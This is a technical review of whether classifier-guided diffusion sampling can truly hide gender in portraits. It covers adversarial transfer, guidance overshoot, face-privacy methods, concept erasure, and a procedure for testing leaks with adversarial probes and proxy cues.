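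The same formula suggests that late steps are risky even with a noise-trained classifier. The slope is at most $1.6\,C$ at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the limit rises to $80\,C$ at $\sigma = 0.01$, so the formula constrains the slope less as the image becomes clean. Late steps are also when guidance lowers the loss most reliably, and by then mostly fine detail is left to change. In the indigo bird runs, the loss went up and down at first and then dropped quickly. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) likewise found guidance ineffective early in the run.

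Strong guidance makes this problem worse. Each sampling step combines the generator's score with the classifier's gradient, and a larger guidance scale, which multiplies the gradient, gives realism less weight. Dai and colleagues found that the guidance scale greatly affected how often they fooled the classifier, and that extremely large values produced unrealistic images.

A gradient with a separate component for every pixel can also produce patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Shen and colleagues counter this by making ten randomly shifted, resized, recoloured or partly blanked copies of the clean-image estimate and averaging the gradients from them. Shifting an image by a few pixels mostly stops a finely tuned pattern from working but leaves a beard recognisable.

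Shen and colleagues tested their method by steering with one version of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and scoring the results with a larger version, so that images could not score well merely by exploiting the guiding network. Their method scored 27.7, against 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier ones. The test is fairly mild because the two versions are closely related, and the method also changed the step size. Shen and colleagues concede that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

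### Transfer to other classifiers

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools classifiers that weren't used to make it. Dai and colleagues measured how often this happens when diffusion guidance is used to attack a classifier on purpose. They conditioned a generator on one class of object and added a classifier's gradient towards another. Their images fooled the guiding classifier, ResNet-50, 99.8% of the time, but three other classifiers only 15% to 21% of the time. A fourth, BEiT, misclassified 78.8% of them. Two other diffusion-based attacks had almost the same success rate against BEiT, so it may simply misclassify many generated images.

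In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with ResNet-50 and eight other classifiers. The table gives the share of images each one misclassified.

| Images | ResNet-50, used for the attack | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 2.9–10.9% |
| Photographs with tiny pixel changes | 99.4% | 4.4–11.8% |
| Generated with classifier guidance | 99.6% | 25.8–35.0% |
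| Generated by NatADiff, random target class | 96.9% | 36.8–60.1% |
| Generated by NatADiff, similar target class | 99.3% | 45.3–72.1% |

The tiny pixel changes come from a standard attack that limits how far each value can move. They defeat ResNet-50 almost completely but raise no other classifier's error rate by more than about four percentage points.

Classifier guidance appears to transfer better, but the figures probably overstate how well, because the baseline is photographs and a generator can draw the wrong object without any attack. The error rates also hardly depend on which classifier was the guide. DeiT, one of the eight classifiers, misclassified 32.8% of the images when ResNet-50 was the guide, and 35.7% and 36.0% with two quite different guides. These rates would probably vary more if the errors came from weaknesses particular to each guide.

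Collins and colleagues also found that images made with and without this guidance were nearly identical. Their generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, works on a compressed version of the image, so steering that version instead of the raw pixels does not prevent the problem.

NatADiff transfers better because it changes what the picture shows. It prompts the generator with both class names, such as "banana" and "burger", and averages the classifier's gradient over transformed copies. Other classifiers then respond to visible features of the banana. (Some of their errors are arguably fair descriptions of a mixed picture.)

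These attacks are designed to make a classifier confidently choose the wrong class out of a thousand object classes. A sampler steered to make a gender classifier's output 50/50 can stop there, which takes a smaller change to the image, so other classifiers have less change to respond to.

### Why guidance overshoots its target

Even a perfectly smooth target does not guarantee that guidance behaves as intended. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study guidance towards any reward $r(x)$, meaning a score that the sampler should raise. Ideally, guidance would give each image $x$ the weight $p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To do this exactly, the sampler has to follow the gradient of

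$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X)}\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

an average over all the finished images $X$ that the current noisy image could become. Practical methods replace the average with a few guesses at the finished image, often just one.

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out how guidance changes a quantity that follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, when the reward is $-(x-a)^2$ and $a$ is the ideal value. Let $u = \lambda\sigma^2$. Exact guidance moves the mean a fraction $2u/(1+2u)$ of the way to $a$ and multiplies the variance by $1/(1+2u)$. Under the noise schedule they analyse, guidance with one guess per step moves the mean a fraction $\sqrt{\pi u}\,e^{-u}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{u})$ of the way, where erfi is a standard function related to the bell curve, and multiplies the variance by $e^{-2u}$.

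| $\lambda\sigma^2$ | Distance covered, exact | Distance covered, one guess | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.25% |

The samples overshoot the target and crowd together. More guesses help very little, because the results with $k$ guesses and with one differ by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\log k}$.

Near 50/50, entropy falls with the square of the classifier's logit, so using entropy for debiasing acts like a reward of this type with $a = 0$. Suppose a system redraws portraits, and without steering the logits have mean +2 for women and −2 for men, each with standard deviation 1. A threshold at zero identifies the gender 97.7% of the time. Exact guidance with this quadratic reward at $\lambda = 3$ lowers that to about 78%.

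With one guess per step, the women end up near −0.52 and the men near +0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average entropy of about 0.95 bits looks excellent, but anyone who reverses the classifier's answers can recover every person's gender. The case is artificial, but it shows that over-optimisation can separate the groups again while the entropy stays high.

The remedy that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose is to weaken the guidance while the finished image is still uncertain:

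$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma^2_{1|t}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{1|t}$ is the variance of the finished image given the current noisy one. In the example, guidance starts at one seventh of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. For bell curves with the same variance in every direction, this gives exactly the intended result. For real images nobody knows the variance, so $\sigma$ becomes a setting to tune.

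On FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model, ordinary guidance with a reward for blueness produced a flat blue picture that had lost the artist and candles in the prompt, while damped guidance produced a very blue picture that kept them. These are individual examples, not measurements. Damping also puts a larger share of the steering in the late steps, so with an easily fooled classifier it could reduce the overshoot but encourage adversarial detail.

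Their analysis also gives a reason to doubt that steering will find androgynous faces. When the possible images form well-separated clusters, guidance based on a few guesses can hardly move a sample from one cluster to another, however high the reward there, because those guesses usually fall in the cluster the sample is already in. If a generator's images of men and women form two such clusters, steering may only be able to adjust a man's face until the classifier is undecided.

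### When steering changes visible content

The main reason for optimism is that the generator pulls every sample back towards realistic images, and androgynous faces are realistic. But this pull often fails to erase adversarial patterns. Collins and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples tend to lie imperceptibly close to natural images, so the score barely pushes samples away from them. They suggest that the easiest way to satisfy both the generator and the classifier is therefore a natural-looking picture with a hidden pattern.

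Training a classifier on adversarial examples can make it harder to satisfy without removing the attribute. Kawar and colleagues add noise to a photograph, alter it with an adversarial attack until their classifier mislabels it, and then train the classifier to give the correct label. Superficial patterns no longer fool a classifier trained this way, and its gradients highlight features that people associate with the class. Training with noise alone has a similar but weaker effect, which may be why Dhariwal and Nichol saw no adversarial examples.

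When Kawar and colleagues used the robust classifier to steer a generator towards a class, FID improved slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85, and precision, a measure of realism, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Variety fell a little. Of 5,018 human judgements on 200 pairs of images, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image and 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's. These results show better images, and the steering did not use the network that computes FID. But neither FID nor a preference survey measures whether an unseen classifier can still read an attribute that somebody tried to hide. The best evidence that visible changes carry over to unseen classifiers comes from NatADiff, which tested adding features, not removing them.

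A robust classifier could make one part of the problem worse. Kawar and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often rely on weak correlations, whereas robust ones are more likely to use highly informative features. Steering with a robust gender classifier would therefore work well for removing beards, but the classifier would be poor at detecting the many faint differences that can together reveal gender.

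Another option is to steer inside the generator. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, break the activity of one of its layers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They use a small classifier's gradient to find the features that matter most for gender, and strengthen or weaken only those. The later layers then turn the edited activity into a picture, and the changes are easy to see: shorter hair, a moustache, a head turned to the side.

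Shi and colleagues tested their method on a face generator that drew men and women in a ratio of about 3 to 7. The method reduced the distance from an even split from 0.226 to 0.002 for gender, but only from 0.718 to 0.447 for race. Their goal was to balance attributes, not remove them. The results support the claim that internal features control visible content, but they don't show whether such edits could prevent an unseen classifier from detecting the attribute in a face.

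### Face privacy

Face recognition researchers met the transfer problem years before anyone steered a diffusion model for privacy. In 2017, Mirjalili and Ross altered portraits so that one particular gender classifier failed but a commercial face matcher could still recognise the person. *PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) reports that the alterations did not work on gender classifiers that had not been used to make them.

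The next attempt, in 2018, was the semi-adversarial network, which is trained to redraw a portrait so that a gender classifier gets the gender wrong but a face matcher still recognises the person. The redrawn portraits also confused two gender classifiers not used in training. However, Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018), in *Gender Privacy*, acknowledge that a human observer may still be able to tell the gender. They rightly conclude that if a person can do this, then in principle some unseen classifier can too.

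They responded by training five such networks, each against a different gender classifier, hoping that at least one of the five portraits would fool any given classifier. They tested the portraits on nine unseen gender classifiers, using four sets of faces. The results varied widely, and some altered portraits were easier to classify than the originals. But for every classifier, picking the best of the five portraits for each person reduced its performance.

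But this selection used both the person's true gender and the output of the classifier under attack, which somebody posting a photograph would not have. A realistic alternative is to pick one of the five at random. Mirjalili and colleagues found that this usually worked better than a single network, but they present the results as curves and give no error rates. They left the question of what human observers can see to future work.

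PrivacyNet extends the idea to race and age. Given a portrait and a set of target labels, its generator learns to produce a face that an attribute classifier gives those labels and a face matcher still recognises. The attribute classifier trains only on real photographs. The generator is also trained to rebuild the original portrait from the altered one, given the original labels. This works against removal, because it rewards the generator for preserving details that would reveal the gender, such as the shape of a beard.

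Mirjalili and colleagues report equal error rates for PrivacyNet. An equal error rate is a classifier's error rate at the threshold where it errs equally often on both groups, so it is also a balanced error rate (BER). The last column below gives the lower bound on TV from each rate, using $\mathrm{TV} \ge |1 - 2\,\mathrm{BER}|$.

| Unseen classifier | Error rate on altered faces | Total variation distance, at least |
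|---|---|---|
| Commercial gender classifier | 20–40% | 0.2–0.6 |
| AFFACT and IntraFace, gender | above 60% | 0.2 |
| Commercial race classifier, two data sets | about 20% | 0.6 |
| Commercial race classifier, two others | about 10% | 0.8 |

PrivacyNet was designed to make unseen classifiers perform substantially worse, and it does. But every row shows that the attribute was not fully removed. The commercial program still gets gender right 60% to 80% of the time, and the other two gender classifiers would be right more than 60% of the time if their answers were reversed. Race can still be read correctly in 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 99% for the race classifier on unaltered faces.

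Some of the leakage may result from keeping people recognisable. When Mirjalili and colleagues trained a version without the face matcher, it disrupted the gender classifiers more, but face matchers did much worse at recognising the people in the altered portraits.

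## Testing with probes the steering never used

The commercial gender classifier that still recognised most of PrivacyNet's altered faces gave an informative result because it had played no part in altering them. A determined attacker can do more than run an existing program. *SEBA* (2024), a framework for evaluating the anonymisation of faces, voices and other biometric data, assumes an attacker who knows the method and settings used and has additional biometric data to train on. The attacker lacks only the secrets used in the process, which for a sampler would presumably include the random noise of each run. Such an attacker can steer a collection of labelled photographs in the same way and train an adversarial probe on the results. Yang and Ardakanian assumed a much weaker attacker, an outsider who did not know the data had been altered, although they did try newly trained attackers on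 one of CLOAK's data sets.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (2023) argues that researchers uncritically adopted methods for testing recognition systems to test anonymisation. A recognition system is good if it usually works, but a privacy method has to be judged by the best attack on it. The paper recommends training the recognition system on anonymised data, trying several such systems, and choosing test data that make anonymisation harder.

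In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, Osorio-Roig and Rathgeb (2021) recovered gender with up to about 90% accuracy from face representations designed to conceal it. Their attacker needed only a working copy of the privacy algorithm and a fairly small set of labelled faces. Earlier work had reported impressive protection, but generally without considering attacks aimed at the method.

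### A test procedure

Take a system that redraws portraits of real people and is meant to hide their gender. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Decide whose attribute S describes, and get the labels from somewhere other than the guiding classifier, for instance from the people themselves.
2. Divide the people into three groups: one for training probes, one for choosing among them and one for the final test.
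3. Fix every setting of the steering method without using the final test group, then redraw everybody's portraits.
4. Run an independent probe with a different architecture and different training photographs from the guiding classifier's.
5. Train adversarial probes on the first group's steered portraits with the true labels, starting with a linear probe and moving up to large networks.
6. Ask human raters to name the gender in steered and unsteered portraits, mixed together.
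7. Use the second group to find the strongest probe, and report its result on the third group along with the results of all the others.

The training and test sets have to be split by person, because otherwise a probe can do well by recognising faces. If ten portraits of the same woman are in the training set and an eleventh is in the test set, the probe only has to match the eleventh to the others. This mistake can be caught by assigning each person one of two labels at random and retraining the probe. With a proper split, test accuracy stays near 50%. If it is clearly higher, the probe is recognising people, or the two sets share something else that they shouldn't.

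Human raters need unlimited viewing time. Deng and colleagues showed emotional faces for only a fifth of a second, which is suitable for studying perception but not for testing privacy. Raters can also practise on steered portraits with the answers given, which makes them a kind of adversarial probe. If they can identify the attribute, it is plainly still there, but their failure would be little evidence of what a network could detect.

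Accuracy alone can miss a leak because it depends on the probability threshold the probe uses to separate "man" from "woman". Suppose a probe gives every man's steered portrait a 57% probability of showing a woman, and every woman's portrait 61%. With a 50% threshold, it labels every portrait "woman" and has a BER of 50%. Raising the threshold to 59% makes every label correct.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman's portrait scores higher than a randomly chosen man's, with ties counting as half. It is 100% in the example, compared with 50% for chance. But if the women's scores are all either very high or very low and the men's are all in the middle, the AUC can be 50% even though two dividing lines would separate the groups perfectly. An adversarial probe can learn that kind of rule from steered portraits, so measuring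 AUC does not replace training one.

### Which images to train on and which to test on

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Result at chance | Result away from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Steered images | The usual signs no longer match the labels, but unusual signs may remain | The attribute leaks, even if the probe is mostly wrong |
| Steered images | Other steered images | This kind of probe could not learn to recover the attribute from this much data | The attribute leaks, even if ordinary classifiers fail |
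| Steered images | Real photographs | Training on these images does not teach a classifier to recognise the attribute in real people | The steered images probably still contain some usual signs, perhaps with reversed labels |

Only the middle row directly tests removal, because its probe is the only one that can learn whatever signs the steering left behind. This mattered for ObscureNet's recordings with randomly mixed labels, where only the probe trained on altered recordings could recover gender.

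The first row is still useful because it requires no training on steered images and many real observers will use an ordinary classifier. A failure there also establishes that a leak exists, so there is little point in training adversarial probes to show it.

The last row includes the word "probably" because a network trained on meaningless labels still learns some rule. If that rule happens to involve hair length, the network might classify 60% of real photographs correctly, or 40%, even though the steered images contained no information about their labels. Testing on more photographs won't help, because the network learned the rule by chance during training. A researcher can repeat the training with shuffled labels, perhaps fifty times, to see how far accuracy strays from 50% by chance.

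### Making sure the probe works

A probe that fails on steered portraits may be a bad probe. The positive control is to train and test the same kind of probe on unsteered images, where it must succeed. The best unsteered images are portraits redrawn by the same generator with the steering switched off. Redrawing alone can blur or replace much of a face, and a comparison with the original photographs would make that loss look like an effect of the steering. With PrivDiffuser's MotionSense recordings, for example, gender accuracy was already close to chance before any steering, so the final result was little evidence that steering worked.

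This control is limited because a probe that can learn obvious cues in unsteered faces, such as beards and make-up, may still be unable to learn a faint difference in skin texture. A researcher could also plant a faint signal, for example by brightening the women's steered portraits just enough that an ideal probe would be right 60% of the time. If the probe under test misses the planted signal, its failure to find gender is very weak evidence that the steering removed gender.

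The amount of training data matters for the same reason. Suppose gender shows in 10,000 independent features, each with mean +0.01 for women, mean −0.01 for men and standard deviation 1. The best possible probe adds them up and is right 84% of the time, as in the earlier example with a hundred stronger features. A real probe has to learn from examples whether each feature tends to be higher for women or for men. The table shows roughly how accurate it would be if it weighted each feature by the average difference between the women and men in its training set.

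| Steered training portraits | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 83% |

A study that trains its probe on a thousand portraits would report a modest leak where an attacker with a hundred thousand would find a severe one. Plotting the probe's accuracy against training set size helps, because if the curve is still rising at the largest size, the study underestimates the leak.

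### How many test images

With $n$ independent test images, divided equally between the groups, the standard error of a probe's accuracy at chance is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For 1,000 images, that is 1.6 percentage points, so a probe that guesses at random will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. A score of 52% is therefore almost no evidence that a probe does better than chance.

To detect a true accuracy of 52% takes a bigger test. Suppose the researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, looks only for accuracies above 50%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the leak. The number of images is then

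$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{0.52\times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}900.$$

A one-sided test suits adversarial probes because they learn from the true labels which answer matches which class. A probe trained on real photographs can have an accuracy above or below 50%, so it needs a two-sided test and somewhat more images. If the probe's scores for each class are normally distributed with equal variance, an accuracy of 52% corresponds to an AUC of 52.8%. Testing the AUC then requires only about 2,600 images, because it uses the full ranking of scores instead of a single threshold.

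Two points above chance may seem too little to worry about. But a person may have many steered pictures online. If a probe is right 52% of the time and its mistakes are independent from picture to picture, a majority vote over 100 pictures of the same person is right about 66% of the time, and over 1,000 about 90%. (The mistakes would in practice tend to repeat, which makes the vote less accurate.)

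That repetition also weakens the test. With $n$ images in total, $m$ of each person, and a correlation $\rho$ between the probe's mistakes on the same person, the effective number of images is $n$ divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand images of a hundred people are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Adding people therefore improves the test much more than adding images of the same people.

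Another difficulty is that the best of many probes can score well by luck. If ten probes all guess at random on the same 1,000 images, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of them will score 52.4% on average. The procedure therefore chooses the strongest probe on one group of people and reports its result on another. Similarly, in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) use half of each test set to choose the probes' settings and take all their results from the other half.

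Even a large and well-run test only limits how accurate the tested probe can be. If a probe is right on 50% of 3,900 images, its true accuracy is unlikely to be above 51.3%, but another probe could still be right 80% of the time.

### What stronger probes found

Researchers have most often run this kind of test on representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from a text or an image. The results don't transfer directly to pictures, but attributes are easier to remove from representations than from pixels, so the failures are still relevant to images.

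Adversarial training trains an encoder against a classifier that learns to recover an attribute, until the classifier fails. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on the finished representations and could still recover the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) cite this work in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* for the general point that defeating the adversary used in training does not guarantee removal. Defeating the classifier that guides a sampler is even weaker evidence of removal, because that classifier is never trained on the images it helps to make.

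*LEACE* makes the averages of all groups equal, which provably defeats linear probes but guarantees nothing about other kinds. Cai and colleagues measured the difference on image features, including features of faces. They wanted to let a service release such features while hiding certain classes, such as one person who has asked for deletion. The table shows averages over 21 combinations of network, data set and number of hidden classes. In its last column, a neural network only has to tell whether a feature list came from a hidden class, not which one.

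| Treatment of the features | Linear probe names the hidden class | Neural-network probe names it | AUC for "hidden class or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% | 94.7% |
| QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% | 83.2% |
| ERASE-M | 0.04% | 0.09% | 54.1% |

After LEACE, the neural network is right three times as often as the linear probe. The linear probe's 22.8% accuracy need not contradict the proof, which limits the average penalty on the fitting data, not accuracy on new data. QLEACE also equalises the groups' covariances, and both probes then nearly always fail to name the class, but the neural network can still tell hidden classes from the rest fairly well. ERASE-M, Cai and colleagues' own method, moves each hidden class onto the distribution of the remaining classes, matching its centre and shape.

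They also tested a simplified ERASE-M that matches only the centre. Against this version, a linear detector got an AUC of 54.6%, one based on similarity to training examples 58.4%, a small neural network 71.8% and a slightly deeper one 73.8%. Against the full method, the linear detector and the deeper network both got 54.1%. The two versions would have seemed about equally good if tested with the linear detector alone.

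These experiments hid object categories and individual identities, not gender or race. Images of a hidden class can resemble a class that nobody wants to hide, but hiding gender requires images of men and women to resemble each other.

### When a probe fails to learn

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found a misleading failure when removing gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. After they applied an incomplete version of their method, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance. But a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies each item by its similarity to selected training examples, was right about 80% of the time on the same data. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the SVM.

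So the information was still there, and the networks had failed because they were hard to train. Yang and Ardakanian had taken a similar difficulty in training as a sign that CLOAK had removed gender. Akbari and colleagues' result shows that this inference is unsafe when only one kind of probe has been tried.

For their own tests, they train ten probes (three neural networks and seven SVMs with different settings) and report the highest accuracy. With the best of the earlier methods they compared, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 points above chance across three data sets, although some of those methods were designed to resist nonlinear probes. Obliviator, their complete method, brought it close to chance. Reporting the maximum slightly exaggerates any leak, which makes it a sensible measure for supporting a claim that there is none.

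Akbari and colleagues also check whether a flexible probe, a five-layer network, can fit its own training data. If men's and women's representations overlap almost completely, the probe should fail to separate even the examples it trained on. Its training accuracy fell to nearly chance as the erasure went on. They prefer this evidence to two-dimensional plots, like those Choi and colleagues printed for their switched images, because such plots distort distances.

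They acknowledge that the check depends on choosing a reasonable degree of flexibility, since some probe can nearly always memorise the labels when there are few examples in many dimensions. This makes the check hard to use on images. An image network can memorise thousands of portraits with arbitrary labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a leak. Poor training accuracy can result from either overlap or bad training, and distinguishing them requires the controls.

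Simai and colleagues show the same weakness in a different way. They used several published methods to change a language model's internal states so that its text would be less toxic, then trained fresh probes to tell which states had originally been toxic. After one of these methods, a probe was right 71.3% of the time, but a new probe was right 84.9% of the time when they undid the transformation first. Undoing a known transformation cannot add information, so the first probe had missed a good deal of the information that remained. *SEBA* assumes that an attacker knows the method, and such an attacker could also undo the transformation before training a probe.

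### A test with several families of probe

Simai and colleagues mainly present a new eraser. An encoder compresses a language model's representation of a text into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from the code and the sensitive attribute. Because the decoder gets the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any dependence between the code and the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code loses no information except the attribute. They make clear that the proof does not guarantee that training will reach that state.

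The table gives each probe's accuracy on the attribute after erasure. The race labels come from the dialect of the tweets, not from the people who wrote them.

| Data and attribute | Always naming the larger group | Neural network | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
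| Tweets labelled for sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

The leaks are small, but the nearest-neighbour probe, which just copies the labels of the most similar training examples, found the largest ones on two of the three data sets. On the first set of tweets, the neural network scored about 3 points above the baseline and the nearest-neighbour probe about 7. The reported results may make the eraser look slightly better than it is, because for their main comparison Simai and colleagues trained it five times and reported the run with the best balance of usefulness and leakage.

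They then tested independence without any classifier. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two quantities and, with a suitable choice of similarity measure, is zero only if the quantities are independent. On a finite sample it is never exactly zero, so they compared the real value with 500 values computed after shuffling the labels. They rejected independence if the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated this test on 20 separate samples of each size.

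| Data | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 2,000 | Sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either set of tweets, before erasure | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mentions, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the data were independent, about one sample in twenty should fail the test, whatever the sample size. A researcher with 1,000 examples would have found no sign of race, while one with 5,000 would have found it more than half the time on the first set and half the time on the second.

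The sentiment result is especially informative because all three probes had come within about one point of the baseline. That baseline is high because 63% of the tweets belong to one group. A probe can detect a faint trace of the attribute and still get its best accuracy by predicting the larger group nearly every time. AUC or the BER on a balanced set would be more sensitive. The permutation test could also be useful for steered images, but it would have to run on a network's features and would miss anything those features leave out.

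### Probes and correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*: a gender probe may use anything correlated with gender in the training data instead of gender itself. They prove that this can happen even when the gendered features alone would give perfect accuracy.

Many classifiers are trained to separate the groups by as wide a margin as possible. For example, portraits might be described by two numbers, one for a gendered feature and one for how much the person smiles. If the women among the hardest cases have +1 on both and the men have −1 on both, a probe that uses only the gendered feature separates them with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally has a margin of about 1.41, so training will favour it, although it makes no fewer mistakes.

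A method that erases whatever this probe uses will remove the sum of the two features and leave their difference, which still depends on gender and now also on smiling. Kumar and colleagues tested a popular method that trains a linear probe, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. They applied it to a text classifier that did not use the unwanted concept, so an ideal method would not have changed the classifier's behaviour. In their synthetic data, where the task was to detect number words and the unwanted concept was sentence length, the classifier eventually fell to random guessing. Even stopping early could leave the classifier relying on sentence length when it had not done so before.

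The classifier that guides steering may rely partly on smiles to predict gender. If so, the sampler could make the classifier's output ambiguous by changing the smile, and leave more of the gendered features in place than that output suggests.

The objection also applies to detection. Suppose the system has to preserve expressions, and 70% of the smiling people in the data are women and 70% of the others are men. Even if the system removed every gendered feature, a probe could still identify gender correctly 70% of the time from the smile. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern with adversarial training on pairs of sentences, where the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level the correlation alone would give. They point out that such a result does not show that the concept's own features are gone. In theory, two representations can give a probe exactly the same accuracy even though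 only one still contains those features.

If a probe detects gender from a smile, how much that matters depends on the purpose. If removal means independence, the smile is a leak, and the person in the portrait has no reason to care which feature revealed their gender. A researcher who wants to know whether steering changed the face itself needs to separate expression from other signs of gender, for instance by testing only among people with the same expression. Kumar and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger argument against steering by a single classifier than against using probes to look for leaks.

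### Models with a concept erased

Related research tries to make text-to-image models unable to draw something, such as a particular object or an artist's style. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of doing this on ten objects and three art styles. Their different kinds of test often disagreed, with some methods appearing thorough on one but failing another. The methods that held up best tended to make the model worse at drawing unrelated things. These results support using several kinds of probe, but Lu and colleagues tested what a model can still produce, while a probe for gender tests what a given image reveals. Steering leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can still draw obvious men and women in other images, which does not count against the portraits it has made ambiguous. A model that can no longer draw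 a beard on request might still redraw a man's portrait in a way that reveals his gender.

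## Traces that remain in the rest of the image

A steered portrait can still reveal the sitter's gender even if no viewer could tell from the face whether it shows a man or a woman. The picture may also include a tie, a handbag or a football pitch, each of which appears more often with one gender than with the other. These are proxy cues, which predict the attribute but are not part of it. If the guiding classifier uses only the face, the steering does not target these cues.

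### What a photograph reveals with the person hidden

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures how much such cues reveal about gender in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. The gender labels record how the people in the pictures looked to others. For each test, the researchers hid the same part of every photograph, trained a network to predict the label from the rest, and tested it on new photographs altered in the same way. The network could therefore learn whatever cues were left. The last two rows of the table use a simpler linear probe.

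| What the probe received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| Only a rectangle with the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The background, with the person's outline blanked out | 79.6% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only a list of the objects in the scene | 75.4% |
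| Only the average red, green and blue of the image | 58.0% |

When a rectangle covers the person, the probe still reaches 70.8%, so the background contains information about gender. Removing the background while the person is visible lowers the probe's score by less than one point, because the background's information duplicates what the person shows. Meister and colleagues conclude that hiding the person shifts the source of the signal to the background.

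Some of the 70.8% comes from the size of the rectangle rather than the scenery. The rectangle shows how much of the picture the person fills, which in COCO averages 18% for women and 13% for men. Blanking out the person's exact outline instead leaves a silhouette, which is also informative. The average colour is probably predictive because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up.

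These cues depend heavily on where the photographs came from. When Meister and colleagues trained the probe on one collection and tested it on the other, with a rectangle covering each person, the AUC was only 58% to 61%. An independent probe trained on other photographs could therefore miss most of the leak in a background, even though an adversarial probe trained on the right pictures would find it. Portraits have less scenery than COCO photographs, so their main proxy cues are more likely to be hair and clothes.

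Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method that learns which pixels to blank out so that a classifier cannot predict gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8% were in the background, but the background makes up most of each picture, and the method probably removed a larger share of the person than of the scene. It still blanked out about a fifth of the background, including content that an object recogniser might need.

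### The limit set by what the image must keep

Sometimes a proxy cue has to stay. Suppose a hairdresser's app needs a customer's hair length but not their gender. Let $W$ be 1 for long hair and 0 for short, and suppose that 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair. If the redrawn portrait shows hair length correctly, anyone can use it to guess gender.

He and colleagues call the AUC that somebody can reach from $W$ alone the imputation ceiling. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of women with long hair, $\pi_0$ the share of men, and $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$. Pick a woman and a man at random and guess that the one with longer hair is the woman. The guess is right if she has long hair and he has short hair, and it is a coin toss if their hair is the same, so

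$$\mathrm{AUC} = \pi_1(1-\pi_0) + \tfrac12\big[\pi_1\pi_0 + (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}.$$

When $\beta$ is negative, one reverses the guess, so the general formula is $\tfrac12 + |\beta|/2$. In the example, only the woman has long hair in 64% of pairs, and the two match in 32%. Matches count half, so the AUC is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$.

With equal numbers of men and women, gender has 1 bit of entropy, and hair length gives about 0.28 bits of information about it. By the data processing inequality, a portrait from which hair length can be read must contain at least that much information about gender.

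Steering a classifier to 50/50 does not remove the traces in the rest of the image. Suppose the guiding classifier uses both hair and face, and long hair makes "woman" four times as likely as "man". To reach 50/50 without changing the hair, the sampler has to give every long-haired customer a face that is four times as probable for a man. Short-haired customers get feminine faces for the same reason. The classifier now outputs 50/50 for everyone, but an adversarial probe can learn that long hair with a masculine face usually belonged to a woman, and it will be right 80% of the time.

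The ceiling, an AUC of 0.80, is the most a probe can achieve if the image contains no information about gender beyond hair length. A probe that uses the whole image could exceed it if other traces of gender remain, so an AUC above 0.80 would prove that they do. An AUC of 0.80 or below would not rule them out.

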